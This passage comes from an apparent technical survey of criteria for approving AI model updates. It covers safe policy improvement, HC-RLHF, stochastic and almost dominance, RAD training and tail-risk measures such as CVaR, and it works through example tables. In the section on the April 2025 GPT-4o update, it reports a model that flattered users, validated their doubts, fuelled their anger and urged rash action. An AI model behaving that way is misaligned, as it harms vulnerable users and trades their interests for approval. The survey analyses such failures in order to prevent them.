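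Scholl and colleagues repaired the method by requiring that, in every situation, the new policy's choices have an average estimated value at least as high as the old policy's. This puts a provable limit on the loss, but a useful limit requires a great deal of data. They tested the method on a simulated boat with 25 positions and five actions, which earns more the closer it drifts to a waterfall, as long as it doesn't go over. The old policy scored 29.5 and the best possible one 43.1. They calculated that, to guarantee a loss of no more than 8 points, over a quarter of the old score, the original SPIBB would need 1,832,114 records of an action in a position before changing how often the boat takes it there. They left the original SPIBB out of the comparison. The repaired method, with the same permitted loss, averaged 29.6 in the worst 1% of runs after 5,000 recorded steps and 32.1 after a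 million. No run came close to losing 8 points, so the guarantee was probably far too pessimistic.

### A held-out test for language models

HCPI and SPIBB learn from records because trying out a new policy on a patient or a power plant could do harm. Records are much less useful for language models. Each word is an action, so HCPI would have to multiply hundreds of probability ratios, one for each word. If a new model gives every word of a 500-word answer a probability just 1% higher than the old model did, that answer counts 145 times. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the data such methods need grow exponentially with sequence length. SPIBB needs to count how often each situation occurs, and few conversations occur twice. A developer can instead run the new model on test prompts before release.

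In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) kept HCPI's final test and its option to return nothing. They drew on the Seldonian framework, which generalizes HCPI by letting users state their own conditions. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) notes that the 2015 work had only one condition, a high probability that expected return would increase.

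The method, HC-RLHF, builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot towards the answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harm, and two models learn to predict these judgements. HC-RLHF then trains a candidate to be as helpful as possible within a limit on predicted harm. It makes this limit stricter than necessary so that the candidate will probably pass a final test on prompts set aside beforehand. The candidate passes if the upper confidence bound on its average harm score is at or below a fixed threshold. If it fails, the algorithm returns no model, and the developer can go back to the base model.

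In 30 trials on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and δ at 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that was unsafe by this measure. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so it only just supports the promised limit of 10%. Chittepu and colleagues also tested five thresholds once each on a model with 3 billion parameters. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the final test, missed the two strictest.

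Because the threshold is fixed, the test does not compare the model with the one it replaces. It also measures only average harm. Ninety-nine answers with a harmlessness score of 10 and one with a score of −500 average 4.9, well above a threshold of zero. Finally, the guarantee depends on prompts in use resembling those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may reword harmful requests to avoid detection, which would weaken the guarantee.

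### Agents that rewrite themselves

Some agents now modify their own prompts, code and tools while the underlying language model stays fixed. They learn mainly from failures, so a modification may repair the tasks that prompted it and break others that used to work. Cai and colleagues split the change in the average accordingly. If Z is the current agent's failure rate, then

J(new) − J(old) = L + (1 − Z) × (average change on tasks that used to succeed).

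L, the contribution of the tasks that used to fail, is Z times the average gain on them. Since results vary between runs, one task can count partly as a success and partly as a failure. A task that the agent solves 70% of the time counts 0.7 towards the successes and 0.3 towards the failures.

Now suppose that expected scores on the old successes change by no more than d on average, counting rises and falls alike. At worst all of the change is loss, and the overall average still goes up as long as

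L > (1 − Z) × d.

With a failure rate of 0.3 and a permitted change of 0.05, L must exceed 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. Since 30% of attempts used to fail, the average gain on those attempts must exceed 0.035/0.3, or about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The Two-Gate rule applies this condition to test results. A modification passes if the estimate of L is high enough and the estimated change on old successes is small enough, with thresholds that leave room for error. If the estimates of L, Z and the change could each be off by 0.01, the required estimate of L rises from 0.035 to 0.01 + 0.71 × 0.06, or about 0.053. The rule is stricter than the average criterion because it treats any improvement on old successes as a possible loss. This limits how good an agent can become before the rule stops approving anything. Because the rule still concerns averages, a small group of users could lose much more than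 d.

Cai and colleagues tried a related test on DS-1000, a collection of data-science programming problems. Three methods of generating modifications produced 96 outputs each, 288 in all. The target was an L of at least 0.05 and an average change on old successes of at most 0.50. An output passed only if confidence bounds from 48 validation tasks met both parts. Two of the 288 outputs passed. They then evaluated the modifications again on 56 other tasks, with three fresh runs per task for both the old and the new agent. On these tasks, 38.5%, 26.0% and 34.4% of the outputs from the three methods met the target.

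The test therefore seems to have rejected many modifications that were good enough, though the exact number is unknown. The 90% interval for the lowest of those percentages runs from 3% to 48%. Meeting the target doesn't guarantee a better agent. With a permitted change of 0.50, an L of 0.05 ensures a higher average only if the agent used to fail more than 90% of the time. But at least one rejected modification did improve the agent. Its estimated L in validation was 0.146, nearly three times the target, but it failed because the lower confidence bound was 0.038. Forty-eight tasks were too few to tell such a modification from a useless one. Later runs showed with 95% confidence that it raised the average on the 56 tasks by at least 0.055.

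### How many tasks are enough

A simple calculation gives an upper limit. Score each task from 0 to 1 under both policies and subtract, so that every difference lies between −1 and 1. For n tasks drawn independently from those that users bring, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(measured gain − true gain ≥ t) ≤ exp(−n·t²/2).

To be 95% sure that the measured gain does not exceed the true gain by 0.02 or more, we need the right-hand side to equal 0.05 when t = 0.02. Solving for n gives 2 × ln(20)/0.02², or about 15,000 tasks. Limiting the error in both directions takes about 18,400. Halving t to 0.01 quadruples both numbers.

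Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the scores, so it must allow for policies that differ as much as possible on every task. Most updates change much less. Suppose the tasks are pass-or-fail and the two policies get different results on 9% of them, with about as many gains as losses. A bound by Maurer and Pontil, which also uses the observed variance, then needs about 3,100 tasks. The usual normal approximation needs about 600, but it can be misleading when a few rare, large losses account for most of the difference. The variance-based bound also helped in the boat example, where Scholl and colleagues' repaired method averaged 35.4 in the worst 1% of runs after a million steps, compared with 32.1 under Hoeffding's.

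### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A larger sample would not have prevented OpenAI's best-known bad update, a new version of GPT-4o that it rolled out in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

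The update's aggregate results on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions had generally looked good, and the small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update on the basis of the good test results. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

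The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Ratings of this kind thus helped both to train the new policy and to judge it. The measured gain was in approval and may have been real, but if people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, that error favours the new policy, as described earlier for scores that developers also train on.

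OpenAI published no figures, so it is harder to say whether better scoring would have been enough. If the new version gave most people slightly worse advice, a score that counted sycophancy as a fault would have had a lower average, and the update would have failed the criterion. But perhaps most people got a harmless compliment while a few in distress were encouraged to do something rash. In that case, even a score that measured every effect correctly might have had a higher average, because 99 users who gain 0.1 each outweigh one who loses 9.

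In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to improve its scoring by giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback. In its fuller account of 2 May, it also changed how it decides whether to launch a model. It committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality even when the A/B tests look good, relying on testers' impressions if necessary.

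## No worse at every level of outcome: stochastic dominance

An average can rise while the lowest scores fall, because gains at one part of the scale can make up for losses at another. Stochastic dominance prevents this by comparing the old and new policies at every score. Economists developed it to compare gambles and investments. Hadar and Russell (1969), in *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects*, and Hanoch and Levy, in another 1969 paper, looked for ways to rank investments without knowing exactly how much the investor values each extra dollar. People judging an AI update have a similar problem, because they don't know exactly how much better an answer scored 8 is than one scored 7.

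### Sorted scores and running totals

Let F(x) be the share of outcomes with a score of x or less. The new policy has first-order dominance over the old one if

F(new, x) ≤ F(old, x) for every score x.

The new policy has no more outcomes at or below any given threshold than the old one did. When both policies have the same number of outcomes, we can check this more easily by sorting each policy's scores from low to high and comparing the two lists place by place. The lowest new score must be at least as high as the lowest old score, the second-lowest new score at least as high as the second-lowest old score, and so on.

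Second-order dominance is more lenient. It allows a lower score in one place if the places below it have gained enough to cover the loss. To check it, add up the sorted scores from the bottom and compare the running totals. Dividing the total of the k lowest scores by k gives their average, so the requirement is that the tail average, the average over the worst share of outcomes, does not fall for any share. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, write this with the quantile Q(p), the score at the point where a share p of the sorted outcomes lies at or below it:

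∫₀ᵖ Q(new, t) dt ≥ ∫₀ᵖ Q(old, t) dt for every p from 0 to 1.

At p = 1 this compares the ordinary averages, so an update with second-order dominance also passes the average criterion. An equivalent definition compares the areas under F up to each score x. That area is the average number of points by which outcomes fall short of x, counting zero for those that reach it. The new policy's average shortfall must be no larger than the old policy's at every x.

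These are the sorted scores of the ten users:

| Policy | 1st (lowest) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Update 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Update 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Update 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Update 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
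| Update 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

And these are the running totals:

| Policy | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 2 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 20 | 26 | 32 | 39 | 47 | 56 |
| Update 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 14 | 21 | 28 | 36 | 45 | 54 | 64 |
| Update 2 | 4 | 8 | 13 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 | 43 | 50 | 58 |
| Update 3 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 20 | 26 | 33 | 41 | 50 | 60 |
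| Update 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 21 | 26 | 31 | 37 | 44 | 52 |
| Update 5 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 27 | 33 | 40 | 48 | 57 |

Update 3's scores match the old policy's in the six lowest places and are a point higher in the other four. Update 5 differs from the old policy only in third place, where it has a 5 instead of a 4. Both updates first-order dominate the old policy, so they also second-order dominate it. Update 2 fails the first-order test because its two highest scores are a point lower than before. It passes the second-order test because its gains at the bottom are larger than these losses, which keeps its running total from the lowest score up ahead throughout.

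Update 1 fails both tests because its lowest score is 1, while the old policy's is 2. It isn't lower anywhere else, and its average is the highest of all. Update 4 falls behind the old policy starting at fourth place in the sorted list and seventh place in the running totals.

### What everyone who wants higher scores can agree on

Suppose a utility function u gives the worth of each score. According to a classical result that *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates, the new policy has first-order dominance exactly when

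E[u(new score)] ≥ E[u(old score)]

for every u that never falls as the score rises. So everyone who prefers higher scores to lower ones can accept the update, however they value the points in between.

To see why, take the simplest such function, a step that assigns 1 to any score above some threshold and 0 to any other score. Its average is the share of outcomes above the threshold. If the new policy does at least as well on every such utility function, it does at least as well on every step. Its share of outcomes above any threshold is then at least as large as the old policy's, which is the definition of first-order dominance. The converse holds because we can approximate any function that never falls, as closely as we like, by adding up steps of different heights, and a policy that does at least as well on every step also does at least as well on their sum.

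Update 2 fails this test, even though its average score is higher than the old policy's. Suppose a score is worth its square, so that a 9 is worth 81 and a 2 only 4. The old policy then has an average value of 35.6, and Update 2 has one of 35.2. A user who has little use for anything but excellent answers could reasonably want to keep the old policy.

Second-order dominance corresponds to a smaller class of utility functions, those that are also concave, meaning that each extra point is worth no more than the one before. Economists call someone with such a function risk-averse. Their building block is a ramp, which rises one for one up to some score x and is flat after that. The average of a ramp is x minus the average shortfall below x, which is why comparing the running totals is enough to test for second-order dominance. Squaring makes each extra point worth more than the last, so it falls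 outside this class and doesn't count against Update 2. Update 1 fails even in this smaller class, because on a ramp that flattens at 2, the old policy averages 2 and Update 1 averages 1.9.

First-order dominance holds however the scores are spaced, because it depends only on their order. This is useful when graders assign the scores, since we don't know whether the step from 8 to 9 on a ten-point scale equals the step from 2 to 3. Changing the spacing can reverse a comparison of averages, as squaring did for Update 2.

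However, the same utility function has to apply to every user, so it values a given score equally in groups A and B. Someone who gives more weight to group B's points, perhaps because B is asking about medication, can still object to Update 3.

### Steadiness and spread

So far, each outcome has been one user's expected score. Comparing the scores of single answers instead can change the verdict. The user in the earlier example used to get a 6 every time and now gets a 10 on six runs out of ten and a 0 on the other four. If this happened to every user, the distribution of expected scores would stay the same and pass both tests, but the distribution of single-answer scores would fail both.

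In *Increasing Risk*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) proved that three definitions of "riskier" are equivalent for distributions with equal averages. The first is that the riskier distribution equals the other plus noise that averages zero whatever the original outcome was. The second is that every risk-averse person likes it less. The third is that it has more weight in its tails, so that we can produce it from the other, at least approximately, by repeatedly moving probability from the centre outwards without changing the average. The unsteady assistant adds 4 points with probability 0.6 and subtracts 6 with probability 0.4, which averages zero, so every risk-averse user should like it no better than the old one.

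They also showed that comparing variances, the usual measure of spread, is not equivalent to checking for second-order dominance. Suppose that under the old policy five users score 4 and five score 8, and that under the new one five score 6, four score 7 and one scores 2. Both policies average 6, and the variance falls from 4 to 2. But the lowest score also falls from 4 to 2, so the new policy does not have second-order dominance over the old one.

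Subtracting the standard deviation from the average score is a common way to penalize risk, but the result can fall even when some answers improve and none get worse. If an update raises the scores of a tenth of all answers from 0 to 10 and leaves the rest at 0, the average minus the standard deviation falls from 0 to −2. Nitsure and colleagues instead recommend measures that agree with second-order dominance, such as the tail average.

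### Whose outcome is no worse?

In *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals* (1965), Strassen proved a theorem that makes first-order dominance more concrete. Applied to two lists of scores, it implies that the new list dominates the old one exactly when we can pair each old score with its own new score so that the new score is never lower than the old one.

*Couplings and Matchings* (Koperberg, 2024) gives a simple proof that the finite version of this theorem is equivalent to Hall's marriage theorem, which concerns when everyone in one group can find a suitable partner in another. To apply Hall's theorem here, we draw a line from each old score to every new score at least as high. A complete pairing exists if and only if any k old scores together have lines to at least k different new scores. The hardest case at any level is the set of all old scores at or above it, because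 their lines lead only to new scores at or above that level. The condition is therefore that, at every level, at least as many new scores as old ones reach it, which is first-order dominance.

An update with first-order dominance can still leave some people worse off. The theorem implies only that some pairing of old and new scores has no losses, but users care about how each person's new score compares with their own old score. Under Update 3, the pairing without losses matches A1's old score of 2 with B1's new score of 2. In reality, A1 rises from 2 to 4, while B1 falls from 3 to 2, B2 from 5 to 3, and B3 from 6 to 5.

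The same two sorted lists could result even if most users were worse off. One user at each score from 3 to 9 could lose a point, seven of the ten in all, while the other three rose from 2, 6 and 6 to 6, 9 and 10. With a million users at a million different scores, everyone except the lowest could drop one place while the lowest rose to the top, and the list of scores would stay the same.

First-order dominance is more persuasive when one person receives all the outcomes. If the list contains the scores of a thousand tasks from one user, some answers may get worse and others better, but the same user receives both. First-order dominance also makes sense for a newcomer who is equally likely to be in any of the ten positions.

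The two lists do provide some information about individuals, because they set a minimum on how many can have lost. Koperberg gives a version of Strassen's theorem for pairings that are allowed to fail for a certain share of outcomes. Under Update 4, six old scores but only three new ones are 6 or higher, so at least three users must have lost something. The actual number is seven. A developer who doesn't track individual users can calculate this minimum but not the actual number.

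### When neither policy dominates

The old policy and its five possible updates make fifteen pairs. First-order dominance ranks three of these pairs, and second-order dominance ranks five. In the other ten pairs, each policy is better than the other under some reasonable utility function. A developer who installs an update only if it dominates the old policy will therefore usually keep the old policy, and will miss improvements such as Update 1.

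Update 1 also shows that a single outcome can block an update. A1's loss of one point blocks it in both orders, although the other places gain nine points between them. If a million people used the assistant and one person's score fell below the old minimum, the update would fail however much the others gained. That may be the right result if the lowest score stands for advice that gets someone killed, but it makes little sense if the score stands for the quality of a party invitation. On a scale with a floor of zero, if the old policy already produces some zeros, the update fails when it produces a larger share of them.

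Dominance is also hard to test because, as Nitsure and colleagues point out, the condition must hold at every level and testers have only a finite sample. The middle of the distribution requires fewer tasks than one might expect. An inequality by Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz limits how far a measured F is likely to be from the true F anywhere on the scale. With about 22,000 tasks per policy, a tester can be 95% sure that the measured gap between the two policies is within 2 percentage points of the true gap at every threshold. That is not many more than the 18,400 that Hoeffding's inequality required for an average.

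At the bottom of the scale, an error of 2 percentage points can hide a large increase in the rate of disasters. If the old policy causes a disaster in one answer out of 10,000 and the new one in one out of 1,000, the two curves differ there by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even a tester who sees no disasters in 10,000 answers can conclude only that the true rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. No finite sample can show that the new policy's worst possible answer is no worse than the old policy's, unless the old policy already gives the worst answer on the scale.

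### Almost dominance

In 2002 Moshe Leshno and Haim Levy proposed a way to rank more pairs. As *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) explains, their almost stochastic dominance covers cases in which strict dominance fails but the region where it fails is relatively small. They measure this region with a violation ratio ε, which is the area between the two distribution functions where the new policy is worse, divided by the whole area between them. For lists of equal length, we can calculate it from the sorted scores:

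ε = total loss over all places / (total loss + total gain).

Update 1 loses one point in first place and gains nine elsewhere, so its ratio is 1/10. Update 2 loses two and gains four, for a ratio of 1/3. Update 4 loses seven and gains three, for a ratio of 7/10.

Leshno and Levy required ε to be below 1/2. *Almost Dominance* (2023) reports that they also proved that their relaxed rule holds exactly when every utility function in a restricted class gives the new policy at least as high an expected utility as the old one. The class limits how unequally points can be valued, since the steepest part of each function can be at most 1/ε − 1 times as steep as the flattest. For Update 1 this factor is 9. If the point lost at the bottom is worth nine times as much as each of the nine points gained higher up, the two policies are equally good. If it is worth ten times as much, the old policy is better.

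Varying ε moves the test between two criteria already discussed. When ε is zero, the test is strict dominance. As ε approaches 1/2, the factor approaches 1, so that in the limit every point counts the same and only the average matters. In choosing ε, a developer therefore decides how much more a point may be worth to someone at the bottom than to someone at the top.

An update can pass a fixed ε and still cause severe harm if the harm is rare. Suppose 100 users all have a 9, and an update raises 99 of them to 9.1 and drops one to 0. The loss is 9 and the gain is 9.9, so the ratio is 0.48, and the update fails at any strict value of ε. Now suppose there are 1,000 users and only one drops to 0. That user still loses 9 points, but the other 999 gain a total of 99.9, so the ratio falls to 0.08 and the update passes at an ε of 0.1.

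Del Barrio and colleagues later proposed a ratio that squares each gap before adding it up. The single loss of 9 then counts as 81, the 999 gains of 0.1 count as about 10 in total, and the ratio is 0.89. Enough small gains can still outweigh a large loss, however. If only one user in 100,000 suffers the loss, the squared ratio is 0.07.

### Dominance tests for language models

Nitsure and colleagues turned the squared ratio into a statistical test for language models and added a second-order version, which compares running totals instead of sorted scores. The null hypothesis is that the ratio exceeds a chosen ε, so the burden of proof is on whoever claims that a model is better, as in a non-inferiority trial. They tried ε values of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4. If we treat the ten users' scores as exact, Update 1 has a ratio of 0.07 in the first-order version and 0.01 in the second-order one, so it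 would pass both even at ε = 0.08, the strictest value, despite A1's loss.

Nitsure and colleagues compared twelve models on 5,000 instructions. They scored each answer on eight automatic metrics, replaced each score with its rank among all the models' answers, and combined the ranks in a weighted geometric mean. The models' quantile curves didn't give a clear order. The tail averages separated the models better, and by that measure Flan-T5 was the riskiest.

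Many leaderboards instead use the mean win rate, which measures how often a model's answer beats another's. Flan-T5 came sixth of the twelve by that measure, although nearly every other method put it close to last. A win rate reflects how often a model loses but not how badly. Judging an update by how often users prefer its answers has the same weakness. An update that is slightly better on nine requests out of ten and disastrous on the tenth wins 90% of the comparisons.

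A second experiment compared toxic language from five open models, using about 10,000 toxic and 10,000 harmless prompts, with ten completions per prompt. MosaicML's MPT 30B did best overall. Among the Llama 2 models, toxicity rose with size, so replacing one with a larger version would have made the system worse on this measure.

Nitsure and colleagues also rank many models without choosing an ε, by averaging each model's violation ratios against all the others. This relative test works for a leaderboard but is weak for judging an update. With only two models, it amounts to setting ε at 1/2. Since the ratio squares the gaps, an update can pass even if it lowers the average. Suppose the lowest of ten scores rises by 3 while eight others fall by 1 each. The ratio is 8/17, or 0.47, so the update passes even though the average falls by half a point.

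More recent work avoids compressing several metrics into one number. Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024) developed a test of almost dominance across several metrics that accounts for how the metrics vary together, described in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*. This matters because a model that is rude on some answers and wrong on others differs from one that is rude and wrong on the same answers, even if their scores on each metric alone are identical.

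*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) allows for options that cannot be ranked. It compares texts written by people with texts from five decoding strategies, which are ways of choosing a model's next word, and keeps every option that no other option dominates. Narrowing this set further would require assumptions about how much each metric matters. Applied to an update, the same approach would often keep both the old and the new policy, leaving the decision between them open.

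### Training a model towards dominance

A developer can also use dominance while training a model. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which replaces the limit on average harm in Safe RLHF with a condition on the whole distribution of harm scores.

RAD compares the trained model with a reference model, here the model before safety training. With costs converted to harmlessness scores, where higher is better, we can split the difference between them into gains and losses across all levels:

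G = ∫₀¹ max(Q(new, p) − Q(old, p), 0) dp

L = ∫₀¹ max(Q(old, p) − Q(new, p), 0) dp.

G adds up the gaps where the new model is better, and L those where it is worse. The change in the average is G − L, and first-order dominance means that L is zero. RAD, however, makes the model as helpful as possible subject to

G ≥ κ,

where κ is a minimum amount of improvement. This condition doesn't mention L, so it permits losses at some levels as long as the gains at others are large enough. If the ten users' scores measured harmlessness, Update 4 would have a G of 0.3 and an L of 0.7. It would satisfy the condition with κ at 0.3 even though it lowers the average by 0.4. Chittepu and colleagues expect L to approach zero as training proceeds, and it may often do so, but the condition doesn't guarantee dominance.

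Training requires knowing how G changes when the model changes slightly. Chittepu and colleagues therefore rewrite G as a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another most efficiently. A pairing matches each old outcome with a new one, and its total gain is the sum of the gains, ignoring pairs that show a loss. Pairing the outcomes in sorted order gives the smallest total gain of any pairing, and that total is G. Under Update 3, pairing each user with themselves gives gains of eight points and losses of four, while the sorted pairing gives gains of four and no losses. L is likewise the smallest total loss of any pairing, so it is zero exactly when Strassen's pairing exists.

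The best pairing can change abruptly when a score moves slightly, so RAD adds a small reward for spreading each outcome over several partners. That makes the measure smooth enough for training, which then repeats these steps:

1. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and a second model, trained on human judgements of harm, scores them.
2. The algorithm finds the scores at a fixed set of levels and compares them with the reference model's scores at the same levels.
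3. It calculates how a small change at each level would affect G, and makes answers more or less likely depending on their helpfulness and their effect on G.
4. If G is still below κ, it gives safety more weight in the next round, and if G is above κ, less.

A developer can also weight the levels. If the weights are equal, G − L is the change in the average, as before. If all the weight is on the worst tenth, G − L is the change in the average over that tenth. Other schemes increase the weight gradually towards the worst outcomes. Under any weighting, meeting the condition improves the weighted score by at least κ minus the weighted losses, so an improvement of κ is certain only if there are no losses at levels with nonzero weight.

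Chittepu and colleagues tested seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. They first trained it to follow instructions and used the result as the reference model. They then trained the models that score answers on BeaverTails, a collection of human judgements about which answers are more helpful and which are more harmful. They set κ at 10 and gave Safe RLHF a comparable target for the average. The reference model gave safe answers 55% of the time and Safe RLHF 93%. The table compares RAD with Safe RLHF, averaged over three training runs. Positive numbers in the middle columns mean RAD was less harmful.

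| RAD weighting | Share of safe answers | Weighted score against Safe RLHF | Average score against Safe RLHF | HarmBench wins / losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.92 | +7.9 | +7.9 | 38.0% / 39.8% |
| Around one level (VaR) | 0.88 | −3.0 | −66.1 | 39.6% / 31.8% |
| Worst tenth (CVaR) | 0.97 | +56.6 | −12.5 | 28.6% / 24.9% |
| Linear | 0.94 | −0.5 | −7.3 | 34.2% / 28.9% |
| Wang | 0.96 | +27.9 | +5.7 | 24.7% / 25.5% |
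| Power | 0.96 | +9.5 | −3.5 | 30.4% / 20.7% |
| Exponential | 0.96 | +22.2 | +8.2 | 28.0% / 19.9% |

All seven versions of RAD were far safer than the reference model, but their advantage over Safe RLHF depends on the weighting. The version with equal weights, which is closest to plain first-order dominance, gave slightly fewer safe answers than Safe RLHF. Its average score was 7.9 higher, but that lead is smaller than the standard deviation of 11.2 between runs. The clearer gains came from versions that give more weight to bad outcomes, which suggests that this emphasis helped more than comparing whole distributions did.

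The model that judged these answers had also guided the training, so errors in its scores may have favoured the trained models. To address this, Chittepu and colleagues ran another test on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as an independent judge. All seven versions beat the reference model by a wide margin. Against Safe RLHF, five won more often than they lost. The power and exponential versions had the largest leads, at about 10 and 8 percentage points, while the equal and Wang versions lost slightly more often than they won. These win rates have the weakness that Nitsure and colleagues identified, because they don't show whether the losing answers were slightly worse or catastrophic, which is the most important thing to know when evaluating a method aimed at the tail.

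The version trained on the worst tenth gave the highest share of safe answers, 97%, and clearly beat Safe RLHF on the average over that tenth, by 56.6. But its overall average was worse by 12.5, with a standard deviation of 2.8, and it was less often the more helpful of the two. The weights in the comparison are not normalized, so only the signs of these two differences can be compared, not their sizes. A policy with a lower average, either overall or over the worst tenth, cannot dominate in either order. So on these measurements neither model dominates the other, and a developer replacing Safe RLHF with this version would have to decide whether a safer worst tenth is worth more harm in the other nine tenths.

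## No worse in the worst cases: tail risk

A developer who cares mainly about the worst outcomes can use the tail criterion, which compares policies by the average of their worst outcomes, taken over a fixed share of the total, and ignores the rest. Like the overall average, it can rank any two policies. Most of its vocabulary comes from finance.

### Value at risk and the tail average

Value at risk is the outcome at the edge of the tail. For scores, it is the quantile Q(α), where α is the share of outcomes in the tail. The worst 20% of the ten users are the two with the lowest scores, so the value at risk at 20% is the second-lowest score. That is 3 under the old policy and 3 or 4 under each update. A developer who relied on value at risk would approve all five updates, even though Update 1 lowers the lowest score from 2 to 1, because value at risk doesn't measure how bad outcomes get within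 the tail.

The tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), uses every outcome in the tail:

T(α) = (1/α) ∫₀ᵅ Q(p) dp.

For the old policy, T(20%) is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5. If the share includes only part of an outcome, that outcome's score is weighted by the fraction included. The worst 15% consists of the lowest score and half of the second-lowest, so T(15%) is (2 + 0.5 × 3)/1.5, or about 2.33.

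The mathematicians Rockafellar and Uryasev found another way to write the tail average. Their formula appears in the work of Cai and colleagues and in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* by Besbes and Rieger (2026). For a score X it becomes

T(α) = max over t of { t − E[max(t − X, 0)] / α }.

Here t is a trial threshold, and the expected value is the average shortfall below it. For the old policy at α = 20%, with t = 3, only A1 falls short, by one point, so the average shortfall is 0.1 and the expression equals 3 − 0.1/0.2 = 2.5. With t = 2 or t = 5, it equals 2. Raising t increases the expression as long as less than a share α of the outcomes lies below t, so the maximum is at the edge of the tail. The formula is useful in training because an algorithm can adjust the threshold and the policy together.

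Spectral risk measures are more general. They average all the sorted scores with weights that never increase as the scores get better:

M = ∫₀¹ w(p) Q(p) dp, where the weights w(p) average 1.

Equal weights give the ordinary average, and equal weights on only the worst share α give the tail average. A developer could compromise by giving half the weight to the overall average and half to the average of the worst 20%. The old policy then scores 4.05, and the five updates score 4.2, 4.9, 4.25, 4.6 and 4.1. All five pass, including Update 1, whose higher average makes up for its worse tail, and Update 4, whose better tail makes up for its lower average. Only Updates 2, 3 and 5 meet the stricter requirement that neither average falls.

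### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. Stated for losses, they are:

- If one venture never loses more than another, its risk is no higher.
- Adding a certain loss of k raises the risk by k.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- The risk of two ventures together is at most the sum of their separate risks. This is called subadditivity.

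The tail average (CVaR) and the spectral measures have all four properties, but value at risk lacks subadditivity. Suppose a company runs two independent coding agents, each with a 4% chance per month of destroying data worth $100,000. At the 5% level, each agent's value at risk is zero, because the loss happens in fewer than 5% of months. But the chance that at least one agent destroys data is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the pair's value at risk is $100,000. The CVaR is $80,000 for each agent and about $103,000 for the pair, which is below the sum of $160,000.

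A company that lets each team approve its own updates could have this problem. Both teams would report a value at risk of zero, and the company would still face a serious loss about once a year.

*Subadditivity re–examined* finds, from theory and simulations, that value at risk is subadditive in most practical applications, and concludes that coherence alone is no reason to choose a more complicated measure. That may well be right for investments, whose losses usually vary smoothly. The example of the two agents depends on an all-or-nothing loss, but many of the losses AI agents can cause are of this kind, such as the deletion of a database. And even where value at risk is subadditive, it does not register changes like the one Update 1 makes for A1.

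### Choosing the level

Papers use opposite conventions for the level. Cai and colleagues write α for the share of outcomes in the tail, so the worst 5% has a level of 0.05. Besbes and Rieger write δ for the share left out, so the same tail has a level of 0.95. Confusing the two can change whether an update passes. Under the first convention, a level of 0.2 means the worst 20% of the ten users, where Update 1 fails with 2.0 against 2.5. Under the second, it means the worst 80%, where Update 1 passes with 5.6 against 4.9. Many papers also measure losses, so a lower CVaR is better.

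The choice of tail share also matters when everyone agrees on the convention. These are the ten users' tail averages at several levels, with 100% being the ordinary average:

| Policy | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Update 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Update 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
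| Update 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Update 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
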